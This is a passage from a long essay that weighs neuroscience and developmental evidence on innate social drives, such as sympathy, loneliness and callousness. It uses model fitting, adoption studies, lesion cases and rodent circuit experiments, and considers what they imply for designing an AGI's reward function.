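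The comparison can't settle the question about the two men. A model with a and k fits their choices exactly as well as a model with w alone, so the model with w alone scores better by 4.3 points, the penalty for the extra parameter. We can't infer anything about the brain from this difference, because the penalty would be the same if arousal and sympathy were two separate systems.

The best-fitting model can also change from one sample to the next. Cutler and colleagues found that a model with separate learning rates for self, stranger and nobody fitted best. In the alcohol study, a model with a single shared rate clearly fitted best in both samples. Anyone who uses the first result to argue that people have a distinct system for learning on others' behalf would have to explain the second.

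Before interpreting a parameter, researchers should check that their task can measure it. In parameter recovery, they use the model to simulate the choices of people with known parameters, then fit the model to those choices as if they were real. If the fitted values don't resemble the originals, the task can't measure them. Cutler's team did this with 1,296 simulated people. They also generated data from each of their four models and confirmed that their model comparison identified the one that had produced the data. A recovery test on a and k would fail because the fit could return any pair with the correct product.

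*Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* (Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters to check parameter recovery. In its game, 86 adults guessed the colour of a card using past results and the advice of a man whose honesty varied. The parameter for relying on his advice recovered very well, with a correlation of 0.93 between original and recovered values, and it was unrelated to psychopathic traits (0.02). That is fair evidence against a large difference in how much these people used social information. For a parameter measuring how unstable people thought the card colours were, the recovery correlation was only 0.30. If that parameter's true correlation with psychopathic traits were 0.4, the study could expect to observe about 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, which is too small to detect in 86 people, so finding no relationship is very weak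 evidence that none exists.

The choice of model was also close. In the scores Driessen and colleagues report, the simpler model does slightly better (914.5 against 917.1), but they describe the more complex one as slightly better and used it because their hypotheses required it. The only link they found between that model and psychopathic traits was a correlation of −0.24 between antisocial traits and a parameter for tracking changes in the adviser's honesty. With several parameters and several traits, one correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

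Good recovery shows that a parameter describes the person's choices on that day. A drive set by the genome should still be there next month, so researchers also need test-retest reliability, the correlation between people's parameters on two occasions. If reliability is 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 with a perfectly measured trait will appear as 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32. Low reliability could also mean that the parameter mostly reflects tiredness, mood or the strategy someone tried that day.

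A model can pass all these tests without describing the brain. Moul, Robinson and Livesey (2021), in *Antisocial Learning*, reproduced earlier data on callous traits with a parameter they call "learning window width", which determines what outcomes people come to expect. Winters, Pettine and Sakai, in *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Prosocial Decision Making in Callous-Unemotional Traits*, modelled how people gather information before a decision. Their participants could accept transfers of money between themselves and a charity, and those with more callous traits accumulated information towards accepting the transfers that benefited themselves. Low weight, poor learning and biased accumulation could describe the same underlying difference or three separate ones.

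Studies of brain damage can link a model's parameter to a brain region. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (2025), compared with people without such damage, 28 patients learned less from unexpectedly good outcomes for another person, relative to outcomes for nobody. But many different circuits could produce a lower learning rate, and the finding doesn't show that any of them stores the rate itself.

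### From a fitted model to a reward function

An engineer building a reward component would need much more detail than these models contain. The table compares Gaule's model with what a working component would have to specify.

| | Model of the boys' choices | Reward component for an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Credits and effort, shown on a screen | Who is present, what they feel and how the agent regards them |
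| Output | Probability of agreeing to work | A reward signal that trains the agent |
| Scaling | Two to six credits against a squeeze of the hand | Strength relative to every other reward, at any stakes |
| Learning rule | None (K stays fixed) | How the signal changes later behaviour, and whether experience can change the signal |

The experimenters told the boys exactly how many credits John would get. An AGI won't be told how unhappy a friend is, so the model leaves out the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes does propose inputs for his circuit, but he hasn't specified numerically how the flag, the friend-or-enemy sign and arousal should vary.

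The model estimates how much a boy values helping when he makes the choice. He may have learned that value through years of praise, so copying the fitted weight into the reward function could mistake a result of learning for its source.

Scaling could matter most in a powerful agent. In the example with a K of 0.5, spending 4 units of effort to earn a stranger 6 credits is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so the man refuses. For 1,000 credits, the same formula gives 992. The value would keep rising in proportion for a million credits, or for a million strangers with one credit each if the engineer simply added them up. A person's concern might level off long before that, but we can't tell where from choices over two to six credits.

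## What do studies of development add?

The callous boys in Gaule's study were at least 11 when they squeezed a handle to earn credits for John, so the low weight they gave his credits could have developed over years. Studies that begin in infancy can show which difference came earlier, and adoption studies can separate the effects of birth parents from those of adoptive parents. Research on development also casts doubt on the assumption, common in arguments based on patients, that someone born with a condition is an ordinary person with one part changed.

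### Growing up around a difference

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, use the term Residual Normality for the assumption that if one part of the mind fails to develop, the other parts develop as they would have anyway. This is fairly safe to assume after an adult injury, because the other parts had already developed. But Karmiloff-Smith argued that a genetic change probably has effects throughout the brain, which then develops around them. In *The clue is in the genes . . . or is it?*, she adds that the specialised face and language systems of adults may be the result of development rather than its starting point. If so, the brain of a child with Williams syndrome may never specialise in the usual way.

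Face recognition is her best example. People with Williams syndrome scored in the normal range on standard tests, so some psychologists concluded that this ability had developed normally. But individual test items showed that they did better on faces they could tell apart by a single feature than on faces that differed in the arrangement of features, a difference not found in other people. A drive that looks normal could be misleading in the same way. For example, a man without sympathy might give as much to charity as his neighbours because he likes being thanked.

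Patterns in adults can also differ from those in infancy. In 1999, Sarah Paterson and colleagues found that toddlers with Williams syndrome understood about as many words as toddlers with Down syndrome, although adults with Williams syndrome have much better vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome. Karmiloff-Smith, D'Souza and colleagues report that infants with different syndromes share many social and cognitive difficulties, though older children with those syndromes may differ considerably.

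### The same change, early and late

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith trained networks to form the past tenses of 500 invented verbs, 410 of them regular. An undamaged network got every verb right. To see how much timing matters, they made the same kinds of change to networks before or after training.

| Change | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Losing 80% leaves about 90% of regular verbs correct | Losing 2.5% has the same effect |
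| Adding noise to the internal units | A noise level of 0.2 prevents all learning | Some correct answers remain even at 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply | Little effect | Vowel-change verbs (hide, hid) fall from 100% to 30% correct, while regular verbs barely change |

When a trained network loses connections, it also loses some of what it has learned. An untrained network has no knowledge to lose, only spare capacity, and can learn with the connections that remain. Noise does more harm early because the network never gets a clear example to learn from. Timing also affected the pattern of errors. When early and late noise did similar damage to regular verbs (90 and 87 per cent correct), the networks with early noise got 69 per cent of the vowel-change verbs right, compared with 79 per cent for those with late noise.

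The last row matters most for Byrnes's account of psychopathy, because making a unit respond more sharply means raising its gain. Each unit's activity was

activity = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−input ÷ T))

Lowering T from 1 to 0.25 quadruples the gain, so an input of 1 produces an activity of 0.98 instead of 0.73. A network that had the higher gain from the start adapted to it, but one whose gain was raised after training lost most of its vowel-change verbs.

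The network's adjustment doesn't show that a child could adjust equally well to a low gain on social rewards, because the network received the correct answer after every verb, whatever its gain. A boy with a low social gain gets no such correction, since the weak signal is itself part of what should teach him to care about people. His development might therefore widen the difference between him and other children. A woman whose gain fell at fifty would already have decades of considerate habits.

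Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith also tested Residual Normality directly, in a network with two routes from input to output. Without damage, one route came to contribute more to regular verbs and the other to exceptions. When they damaged one route before training, the other did not develop normally. It took over some of the damaged route's role, and the network as a whole performed worse.

They accept that Residual Normality could hold in other systems. One of their examples is a model of how infants reach for objects, in which one channel tracks where an object is and another identifies it. Neither channel has the information to take over from the other. Innate drives may be more like these channels than like the verb routes. If Byrnes is right about the Steering Subsystem, a hunger circuit can't start responding to a friend's tears. Residual Normality might then hold for the drives but fail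 for everything a child learns from them.

A reply, *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003), objects that no developmental disorder has been shown to produce a fundamentally different mental architecture, and says that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. The simulations can't settle whether Residual Normality holds in children, but they do show that anyone who relies on it has to argue for it.

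### Two kinds of friendliness to strangers

Different early changes can also lead to the same result. People with Williams syndrome have trouble applying the past-tense rule to new verbs. Another of Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's models reproduced this trouble either when the network represented the sounds of words differently or when noise was added to their meanings. Friendliness to strangers can likewise follow from a missing stretch of DNA or from a terrible start in life.

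After Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, British families adopted children from Romanian institutions, where most had gone hungry, lived in filth and had little individual attention. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children from Romania and 52 adopted within the UK. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports how they were doing at ages 6, 11, 15 and 22 to 25. Parents described how their children behaved with strangers, and researchers rated whether each child was too friendly, intrusive or unaware of social boundaries, a pattern psychiatrists call disinhibited social engagement.

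Children who had spent less than six months in an institution were much like the UK adoptees. Of those who had spent longer, 35 per cent still showed the pattern as young adults, compared with 6 per cent of the UK adoptees. It became somewhat less common between the ages of 6 and 15, then levelled off. Interviewers who didn't know how the adoptees had behaved as children saw it in about 41 per cent of the young adults whose parents reported it. Low IQ, by contrast, was common in the long-stay group at age 6 but no more common than in the other groups by adulthood.

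Genes are an unlikely explanation, because the date of the revolution largely determined how long each child stayed, and the short-stay and long-stay groups did not differ in the few risk genes the team checked. But nearly all the children entered soon after birth, so Sonuga-Barke and colleagues can't tell whether the length of the stay mattered or the age at which it happened. About a quarter of the adoptees had dropped out by the last assessment, though apparently not because of how they were doing.

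An experiment gives stronger evidence that care matters. Humphreys, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *Signs of Reactive Attachment Disorder and Disinhibited Social Engagement Disorder*, studied 111 twelve-year-olds whose parents had abandoned them at or shortly after birth. Researchers had randomly assigned some to high-quality foster care and the rest to usual care. Those assigned to foster care showed fewer signs of disinhibited social engagement.

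A clinician might see one of these adoptees and a child with Williams syndrome both start chatting to a stranger in a waiting room. Some of their difficulties overlap too. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi autism* describes autism-like behaviour that began after severe deprivation, persisted into adulthood and often accompanied the friendliness. Some people with Williams syndrome also have difficulties that resemble autism.

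Callousness may better distinguish children who are overfamiliar with strangers after institutional care from people with Williams syndrome, who seem, if anything, unusually responsive to other people's feelings. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review, reports that among adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution, those who were overfamiliar with strangers also had more callous-unemotional traits. Their average score as young adults was 33 out of 72, compared with 21 for the other long-stay adoptees and 20 for people with little or no deprivation. Parents rated both traits, though, and a parent worn out by a difficult child may rate everything more harshly. The review also describes a clinic sample in which all 15 children with both disinhibited social engagement and a second attachment disorder had significant callous traits,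 but none of the five with disinhibited social engagement alone did.

The long-stay adoptees who were overfamiliar with strangers felt about as close to their adoptive parents as the others did. This suggests that their friendliness comes at least partly from something other than a failed search for a parent. It may come from weak wariness, or from a habit that helped them in the institution, where approaching every adult could bring a little more care. Not every neglected child responds this way. *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood* (Kay, Green and Sharma, 2016) traces the diagnosis to a small study of British orphanages whose staff were not supposed to become close to individual children. Some of the children approached everybody, while others withdrew from people.

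### The first signs of callousness

Callousness is harder to study from birth because a baby can't show guilt or its absence, so researchers have looked for earlier signs, especially in how babies look at faces. A 2015 study by Rachael Bedford and colleagues measured how well 213 five-week-old babies followed a moving face and a moving red ball. Babies who showed less preference for the face had more callous-unemotional traits at two and a half. Girls whose mothers had responded more sensitively to them at seven months were later less callous, but the study found no such effect for boys.

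Parents have had little time to teach a five-week-old to ignore people, so the result counts against a purely learned indifference. It fits the explanation that less information about other people reaches the child's social circuits. In Byrnes's theory, for example, the brainstem's crude face detectors might respond weakly. But the babies may equally have found faces less rewarding. Looking less at people also doesn't always lead to callousness. Warren Jones and Ami Klin found in 2013 that babies later diagnosed with autism looked at eyes about as much as other babies at two months, then looked at them less and less.

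Older callous children also make less eye contact. In 2012, Mark Dadds and colleagues asked mothers to look into their children's eyes and show that they loved them. Children with conduct problems and high callous traits looked back less than typical children did, although their mothers were as affectionate as the other mothers. Like SM, callous boys in an earlier study by Dadds recognised fear much better when told to look at the eyes. Attention therefore explains some of their difficulty with faces, but not why they make less eye contact.

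Adoption studies can show whether a child's disposition or home matters more, and each seems to change the effect of the other. In 2016, Luke Hyde and colleagues studied 561 families who had adopted a child in infancy. They asked the biological mothers about their own antisocial behaviour, watched how the adoptive mothers treated the children at 18 months, and measured the children's callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months. Children of more antisocial biological mothers were more callous, although most of the children had little or no contact with these mothers. Children whose adoptive mothers praised and encouraged them more were less callous, and in these homes the biological mother's history mattered less.

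The biological mothers had also carried the children, so smoking or stress during pregnancy may explain part of the link. A callous two-year-old may also well grow out of it. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that callousness is inborn and no home could change it, or that it comes only from bad parenting.

In a second analysis of the same families, Rebecca Waller and colleagues looked for what the children had inherited. Fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless toddlers, who were more likely to become callous, especially when the adoptive mother was less warm. Adults with amygdala damage lose much of their fear without becoming callous, but fearlessness in a child could affect which experiences the child learns from. A fearless boy who isn't bothered by a scolding has one less reason to stop hitting people, and may need a parent's warmth to give him another. If this boy became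 callous, an engineer who blamed a missing sympathy drive would be wrong about how it began. But biological mothers who had little interest in being close to other people also had children who were more callous, so a weak social drive may contribute too.

### Injuries in infancy

If development matters this much, the same injury should have different effects at different ages. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in infancy. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a car at 15 months. The other, a man of 23, had had a tumour removed at three months. Both had grown up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings, yet both lied, stole and showed little remorse, and punishment hardly changed their behaviour.

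People who are injured in this area as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain the right thing to do. Anderson's patients reasoned about moral problems like much younger children. They seem to have missed the learning that the other patients had finished before they were injured. Lockwood's patients, also injured as adults, still did a good deal of work for a stranger.

Two cases can't show how often this happens, and children with early frontal damage vary a lot. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger but still small group. People whose ventromedial damage dated from childhood were more willing than others to approve of breaking a rule or harming someone for their own benefit, and those injured earliest were the most willing. This supports Byrnes's view that the area belongs to the Learning Subsystem. If the area held a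 finished sympathy drive, damage at age fifty should leave a person about as callous as damage at age one, apart from the effects of habits and knowledge acquired before the injury.

Experiments on monkeys give an even clearer contrast. David Amaral's laboratory destroyed the amygdala on both sides in rhesus monkeys with a chemical that kills neurons but largely spares the fibres passing through. In a 2001 study, adults with this damage were less cautious than usual with unfamiliar monkeys and friendlier to them. In another study that year, the laboratory damaged the amygdala in two-week-old infants. Like the adults, these infants had little fear of objects such as toy snakes. But when they met another young monkey, they were more frightened than normal infants, grimacing and screaming.

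The adult experiment alone would suggest that the amygdala makes monkeys wary of strangers, while the infant experiment alone would suggest that it reduces this wariness. Byrnes's sketch of an inborn fear of strangers offers one way to reconcile them, although nobody has tested it on these monkeys. The fear may come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the amygdala learns which individuals are safe and which signs mean danger. If so, an infant without an amygdala could never learn that a playmate is harmless, and its fear would persist. An adult would already have grown calm around other monkeys before losing its amygdala, and would lose only what it had learned about danger. The two experiments also used different companions and tests, which may explain some of the difference.

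### Telling a drive from a habit

Byrnes thinks innate differences mostly work through experience. In the comments under *Social drives 2*, he describes how an innate disposition shapes childhood experience, which then shapes adult behaviour. People try out many ways of acting and repeat those they find rewarding, so over the years they settle into habits that suit their drives. A child prone to social trauma may remember one humiliating day at school for the rest of his life, and the memory may really affect him, but Byrnes suspects that in another family a different day would have had the same effect. He generally prefers to explain personality differences between adults from the same culture by the strength of their drives, mostly because of the research on heritability.

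The Romanian adoptees don't refute this, since that research mostly compares people from ordinary homes and provides little evidence about what happens outside them. They do show that an upbringing can produce a social trait that looks innate. A researcher who met a long-stay adoptee at six, and again at 23 after a happy childhood, might easily conclude that he was born friendly. Early onset and persistence are weak evidence of an innate drive unless researchers know what happened before the trait appeared.

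Checking whether a trait appears under upbringings that differ from the start is more informative. In 2007, Carol Zitzer-Comfort and colleagues compared how parents in the United States and Japan rated their children's sociability. In both countries, parents rated children with Williams syndrome as more sociable than typical children. But Japanese parents rated children with the syndrome about as sociable as American parents rated typical children. The syndrome seems to raise sociability in both cultures, while the culture affects how much of it people see. A researcher who compared only Japanese children with the syndrome and typical American children would have missed the syndrome's apparent effect.

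The order in which behaviours appear could help answer a question the genetic studies left open: whether people with Williams syndrome are unusually attracted to strangers or just not wary of them. Babies typically start smiling at people at around two months and become wary of strangers in the second half of their first year. If the syndrome mainly weakens wariness, babies who have it should behave much like other babies until about seven months and then fail to become shy. If it strengthens the attraction to people, they should stand out within the first few months. Carolyn Mervis and colleagues reported in 2003 that infants and toddlers with the syndrome stared at strangers unusually long and hard, but nearly all of them were past the age at which wariness begins, so either explanation could account for the staring. A proper test would need babies whose deletion was identified at or before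 birth.

A learned habit should appear only after the experiences that could teach it. Innate drives can also appear late, as sexual desire does at puberty, so late appearance doesn't show that a trait is learned. A trait can be learned even if it appears in every ordinary home, because nearly all babies have a few familiar adults who feed and comfort them, and they could all learn the same lesson from that. Children in the Romanian institutions lacked this experience, and many never became properly wary of strangers. Either wariness is learned, or the brain has an inborn circuit for it that needs a few familiar people in order to develop. An engineer who believed the second explanation would have to copy the circuit and also give the young AGI someone to get used to.

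## What do animal circuit experiments add?

In mice, researchers can record individual cells in the hypothalamus, activate or silence a chosen group, and watch what the animal does next. Doctors can hardly ever do this in people. Animal experiments therefore let researchers test the circuits in which Byrnes places the innate drives. For example, finding the cells responsible for a wariness of strangers and switching them off would make it easier to tell whether that wariness is learned or inborn.

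### Mice that miss their sisters

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, tested whether mice have a need for company that works like hunger. They separated adult sisters, kept each mouse alone for up to five days, and then reunited them. The mice were all female because males might have fought or tried to mate. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister afterwards. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. Isolated mice were no more anxious than other mice and no more interested in objects, so the change was specific to company.

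The team then used miniature microscopes to watch neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small cluster in the hypothalamus. Some neurons, the "isolation cells", were active while a mouse was alone, fell quiet as soon as its sister returned, and became active again when the experimenters took her away. Other neurons did the reverse. Neither group responded this way to food, a pup or being hung by the tail. The more active a mouse's isolation cells were, the more it sought company when reunited.

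Liu and colleagues tested whether the cells caused the behaviour, using mice in which an injected drug marks whichever neurons are active at the time. The marked neurons make a light-sensitive protein, so light from an optical fibre can activate or silence them.

| What the team did | What the mice did |
|---|---|
| Activated isolation cells in mice with company | Sought more contact, and avoided the place where this happened |
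| Silenced isolation cells in isolated mice | Spent less time with their sisters at the reunion |
| Activated reunion cells in isolated mice | Spent less time with their sisters, and preferred the place where this happened |
| Silenced reunion cells during a reunion | No more contact than usual |

The avoidance in the first row suggests that mice dislike having the isolation cells activated, as would be expected if the signal works as a negative reward. If the cells only triggered movement towards other mice, a mouse would have no reason to avoid the place where the light came on. Activating the cells before a reunion also increased contact afterwards, and more activation increased it further, as if the mouse had been alone for longer.

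The result in the last row fits less well, because silencing reunion cells should have kept the mice together for longer if those cells end the need for company. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have marked too few of the cells, or that something else can also satisfy the need. Most of these tests used six to eleven mice.

### A drive that a cloth tunnel can satisfy

The same study shows that mice rely on touch to detect company. Mice separated by a perforated divider could hear and smell each other but not touch, and after three days they needed company as much as mice that had been completely alone. Mice without certain touch-sensitive neurons sought less contact after isolation. Isolated mice wanted less company after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, while a bare tunnel made no difference. Soft touch reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation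 cells.

Two mice could therefore seem equally uninterested in their sisters for different reasons, one because light is silencing its isolation cells and the other because it lacks touch neurons. Clinicians struggle to tell a missing drive from a missing input in a patient, but the experimenter knows which one she changed. She could also record from the isolation cells in the Gtf2i mice that worked hard for company, to see whether those mice have a stronger need for it or differ in some other way.

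Touch gives this drive a short route into the hypothalamus, much as hormones do for hunger, so a mouse can miss its sister without having a concept of a sister. The circuit therefore largely avoids the symbol grounding problem, but studying it offers engineers little help in solving that problem for sympathy. The drive resembles the reward for company, C, in the earlier formula. The experiment doesn't show that a mouse cares how its sister feels, and the touch of a cloth tunnel might satisfy an agent with a copy of this drive.

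The drive is also only partly separable from others. Isolation cells send fibres to several brain regions, and Liu's team activated two of these branches separately. Activating the branch to the lateral habenula made mice avoid the place where it happened but didn't affect how much they ate or socialised. Activating the branch to the arcuate nucleus made them eat less, without any sign of dislike or change in sociability. Silencing all the isolation cells to remove loneliness could therefore also affect appetite. The search for company presumably depends on another route, perhaps through neurons that release oxytocin, since silencing those during isolation reduced later contact.

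### Parenting and attack

Other social behaviours also depend on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but the groups don't correspond neatly to drives. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory, which later did the isolation experiments, destroyed preoptic neurons that contain the signalling molecule galanin. Mice of both sexes became much worse at caring for pups, but the males' mating was also impaired.

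In 2011, David Anderson's laboratory used light to activate cells in another part of the hypothalamus, and male mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Three years later, the laboratory found that weak activation of a more specific group of cells there made males mount other mice, while stronger activation made them attack. Testing only bright light would have suggested that these cells controlled only attack.

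An animal may also attack a glove without wanting to hurt anything. Byrnes distinguishes fixed, inborn behaviours, such as a rat's threat posture, from flexible ones that an animal learns because they bring a reward. Only the learned behaviours are direct evidence of a term in a reward function. Annegret Falkner and colleagues reported such evidence for aggression in 2016. Male mice learned to poke their noses into a port for the chance to attack a weaker male, and silencing cells in the same region made them do so less.

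### Voles without the receptor

*But What Behavior?* recounts that prairie voles became the standard animal for studying attachment because trappers kept catching the same pairs together, while the related montane voles usually turned up alone. Researchers study this behaviour in the laboratory with the partner preference test. They tether a vole's mate at one end of an enclosure and a stranger at the other, then record which one the vole huddles with over three hours.

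By the usual standards, experiments in prairie voles made the oxytocin receptor look necessary for pair bonding. According to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, infusing oxytocin into a female's brain made her prefer a partner, while a drug that blocks the receptor prevented this. Other teams used viruses to reduce the amount of receptor in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and this also disrupted bonding.

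In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues used gene editing to test whether voles need the receptor to bond with a mate. They bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation in the receptor gene, and confirmed with a radioactive tracer that none had working receptors. After a week with a mate, both males and females without the receptor still preferred to huddle with it. The result held across all three lines, two enclosure designs and several laboratories. Some pups born to mothers without the receptor also survived to weaning, whereas mice without the receptor can't release milk and lose every pup within a day. But these vole mothers raised fewer pups than usual, and the pups were lighter.

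UCSF's *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the 'Love Hormone' Behind Pair Bonding* (2023) presented this finding as overturning a 30-year-old dogma. In 2025, Annaliese Beery's laboratory at Berkeley found that the oxytocin receptor still matters, in less obvious ways, for friendships between voles of the same sex. Ordinary voles came to prefer a familiar companion after about a day together, but those without the receptor took up to a week. When the researchers put the voles in a mixed group, those without the receptor quickly lost track of their friends.

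Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, tested whether male voles preferred their mates to strangers. After five days with their partners, all ten ordinary males preferred them. Of nine males without the oxytocin receptor, five preferred their partners, three strongly preferred a stranger, and one fell in between. Only three voles preferred a stranger, but the average of a larger group could easily have hidden such a minority.

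When they first met a possible mate, females without the receptor were less sociable than usual, while males without it were more sociable and never struck the female. If the receptor simply amplified all social rewards, losing it should have made both sexes less sociable.

### Why the drugs and the genes disagreed

The drugs may have done more than block the oxytocin receptor. Oxytocin and vasopressin are similar molecules, and a drug aimed at one system can affect the other. Such effects would not explain the results of the virus experiments, though, because those targeted the receptor's gene.

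A vole that has never had the oxytocin receptor may also have developed another way to bond. Berendzen and colleagues checked for this and found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, and no obvious change in one of the vasopressin receptors, though they tested that receptor in only a few animals and couldn't rule out subtler changes. Oxytocin can also act on this vasopressin receptor, so the receptor might have been able to support bonding all along, without any change in the brain. Breeding voles that lack both receptors would test this.

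A similar experiment in mice gives some reason to doubt this explanation, at least for parenting. *Oxytocin Facilitates Allomaternal Behavior under Stress in Laboratory Mice* describes mice that lacked the oxytocin receptor and two vasopressin receptors. In calm conditions they looked after pups as well as their littermates did, although the mothers had no milk. But virgin females that lacked only the oxytocin receptor retrieved fewer pups right after the stress of being restrained. Those that also lacked one of the vasopressin receptors did not show this deficit. Losing the second receptor apparently offset the loss of the first, so the parts of such a system may not each make a separate contribution.

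The receptor may also speed up bonding without being essential to it, as Long and colleagues propose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bond forms when some brain signal reaches 24 units, and that the signal grows by 4 units an hour with the receptor and by 1 without it. An ordinary vole would bond in 6 hours and a vole without the receptor in 24. The receptor would therefore seem necessary in a test at 12 hours but not in a test after a week. This explanation fits the slow friendships well but not all the results on mates, because females without the receptor in Long's experiment preferred their partners after only six hours.

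A person born without a gene is more like one of these voles than like an adult given a drug. If she forms normal attachments, her brain may have compensated for the gene's absence. Timing also mattered for amygdala damage in monkeys, where the same injury had opposite effects on infants' and adults' fear of other monkeys.

### Necessary and sufficient for what?

Liu and colleagues write that activity in the isolation cells "seems to be essential" to social need and is sufficient to trigger interaction. Both claims have limits. Activating the cells triggers interaction only if the rest of the brain is working and there is another mouse to approach. A burst of light also makes the cells fire together in a way they might never do naturally, so their normal role may differ from the effect seen in the experiment.

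The claim that the isolation cells are essential depends on silencing them, which has side effects. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever with precise timing. Suddenly silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the rats' performance, yet rats that had permanently lost this area could still do the task after recovering. The area evidently wasn't needed for the skill, but other regions had adapted to its signals and worked badly when those stopped suddenly. Sudden silencing can therefore make a group of cells look more important than it is, while something missing from birth can look less important than it is. In Liu's experiment, silencing might have reduced sociability partly by disturbing the regions that receive the isolation cells' signals.

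Cornelius Gross, who studies fear circuits in mice, told Cashin-Garbutt (2018) in *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour* that tools that switch whole groups of cells on or off are crude and are "essentially breaking the circuit". He wanted to leave circuits intact and turn their gain up or down.

Animal circuit experiments would be particularly useful for testing Byrnes's account of psychopathy. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* identifies the locus coeruleus, a tiny cluster of neurons in the brainstem, as the main controller of arousal. A researcher could slightly weaken its brief bursts of activity in mice and measure how hard they worked for food, for company and to spare a companion a shock. The food test would show whether low arousal dulls every reward or only those from the compassion / spite circuit. The company test would show whether arousal scales the reward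 of company in the same way as the rewards from that circuit.

### Do rats feel compassion?

Such an experiment would apply to people only if rodents have something like human sympathy. Byrnes cites two experiments on helping. Cristina Márquez and colleagues (2015) let a rat choose between two arms of a maze. The rat got food in either arm, but one arm also fed a companion. Rats tended to choose the arm that fed both, provided the companion had shown it wanted the food. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) shut a rat in a narrow tube that another rat could open from outside. Rats freed strangers of their own strain, but freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped that strain and not their own.

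The second result fits Byrnes's idea that sympathy depends on whom one regards as a friend. But he warns that both results could occur without his compassion / spite circuit. For example, rats may make a particular squeak when happy and find that squeak rewarding, so they would not need to represent what another rat feels. He also knows of no good evidence on whether rats will go out of their way to harm a rat they dislike, as the spite half of the circuit would predict.

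The rat may also open the tube because it wants company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued this in 2014, after finding that rats didn't learn to release a companion into a separate space unless they had first been able to meet it. Silencing the isolation cells with light could help separate the two motives. If a rodent still freed its companion, the need for company that those cells produce couldn't be the whole explanation.

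In 2021, Ye Emily Wu and colleagues described what may be the closest thing to a compassion circuit in mice. Mice groom stressed companions, and the team found that activating certain neurons in the medial amygdala increases this grooming, while silencing them reduces it. These neurons send signals to the medial preoptic area. Byrnes's best guess is that his "thinking of a conspecific" flag is somewhere in the same area, so his theory and the mouse work both suggest searching there. But a mouse could groom a stressed companion by reflex, without finding the companion's relief rewarding.

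### Looking for the same cells in people

Researchers can now check whether people have cells like those in mice. In 2025, John Tadross and colleagues published an atlas of the human hypothalamus covering more than 400,000 cells from donated brains. They grouped the cells into types by which genes were active and mapped where the types lay in slices of tissue. Liu's team identified the isolation cells partly by their active genes, including *Mc4r* and *Cartpt*, so researchers could search the atlas for a human cell type with a similar combination.

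A match in gene activity would show that people have a similar cell, but its function might have changed. In mice, isolation cells respond mainly to the absence of touch, whereas a phone call can relieve a person's loneliness. The human cell might get much of its input from what the person has learned about friends, which gene activity in a dead cell can't show.

Byrnes therefore wants a complete wiring diagram as well. He would start from the brainstem's face detector, follow its connections downstream, and test each target as a candidate for his flag. He thinks a full diagram of a mouse brain is years rather than decades away, and that with enough money a human one could well come before AGI. The friend and enemy cells he proposes would still be hard to find in people, because nobody knows which genes to look for.

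## What combination of evidence would be enough?

A full wiring diagram of the human brain might show which social drives people have, but engineers may need to choose a reward function before one exists. Until then, they have to combine imperfect kinds of evidence. More studies don't necessarily help, because their results may agree only because they share a flaw.

### When agreement means something

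Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith argued in *Nature* in 2018 that replication is not enough to make a finding trustworthy. According to a summary by EASE, an association of science editors, only around 40 per cent of published findings replicate reliably. A finding that replicates may still be wrong, because the second study can make the same mistake as the first. For example, if prisoners exaggerate their kindness on a questionnaire, giving it to a thousand more prisoners won't correct the exaggeration.

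Munafò and Davey Smith recommended triangulation instead. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define this as combining several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. If such approaches give the same answer, their biases are unlikely to be the reason. Their agreement is stronger evidence if the biases would have pushed the answers in opposite directions.

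One of their examples is whether breastfeeding makes children thinner. In many studies, people who were breastfed have a lower body mass index later in life. But better-off British mothers breastfeed more, so wealth could explain the link. In five studies from poorer countries, where better-off mothers did not breastfeed more, the link was absent. A trial in Belarus randomly assigned 17,046 mothers to either encouragement to breastfeed or usual care. The encouragement markedly increased breastfeeding but did not make the children thinner. It might also have led mothers to adopt other healthy habits, but that would have made breastfeeding look more effective, so it can't explain why the trial found no effect on weight.

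Lawlor and colleagues also checked whether breastfeeding was associated with pigeons getting into the house. Families who had breastfed reported fewer pigeons, and the association was about as strong as the one between breastfeeding and less childhood obesity. Breastfeeding doesn't keep pigeons away, so some other difference between the families must explain the first association and could also explain the second. Epidemiologists call this kind of check a negative control. The trials in which Lockwood's patients worked for themselves had a similar purpose, since a drop in effort in those trials would have suggested that the patients' problem wasn't social.

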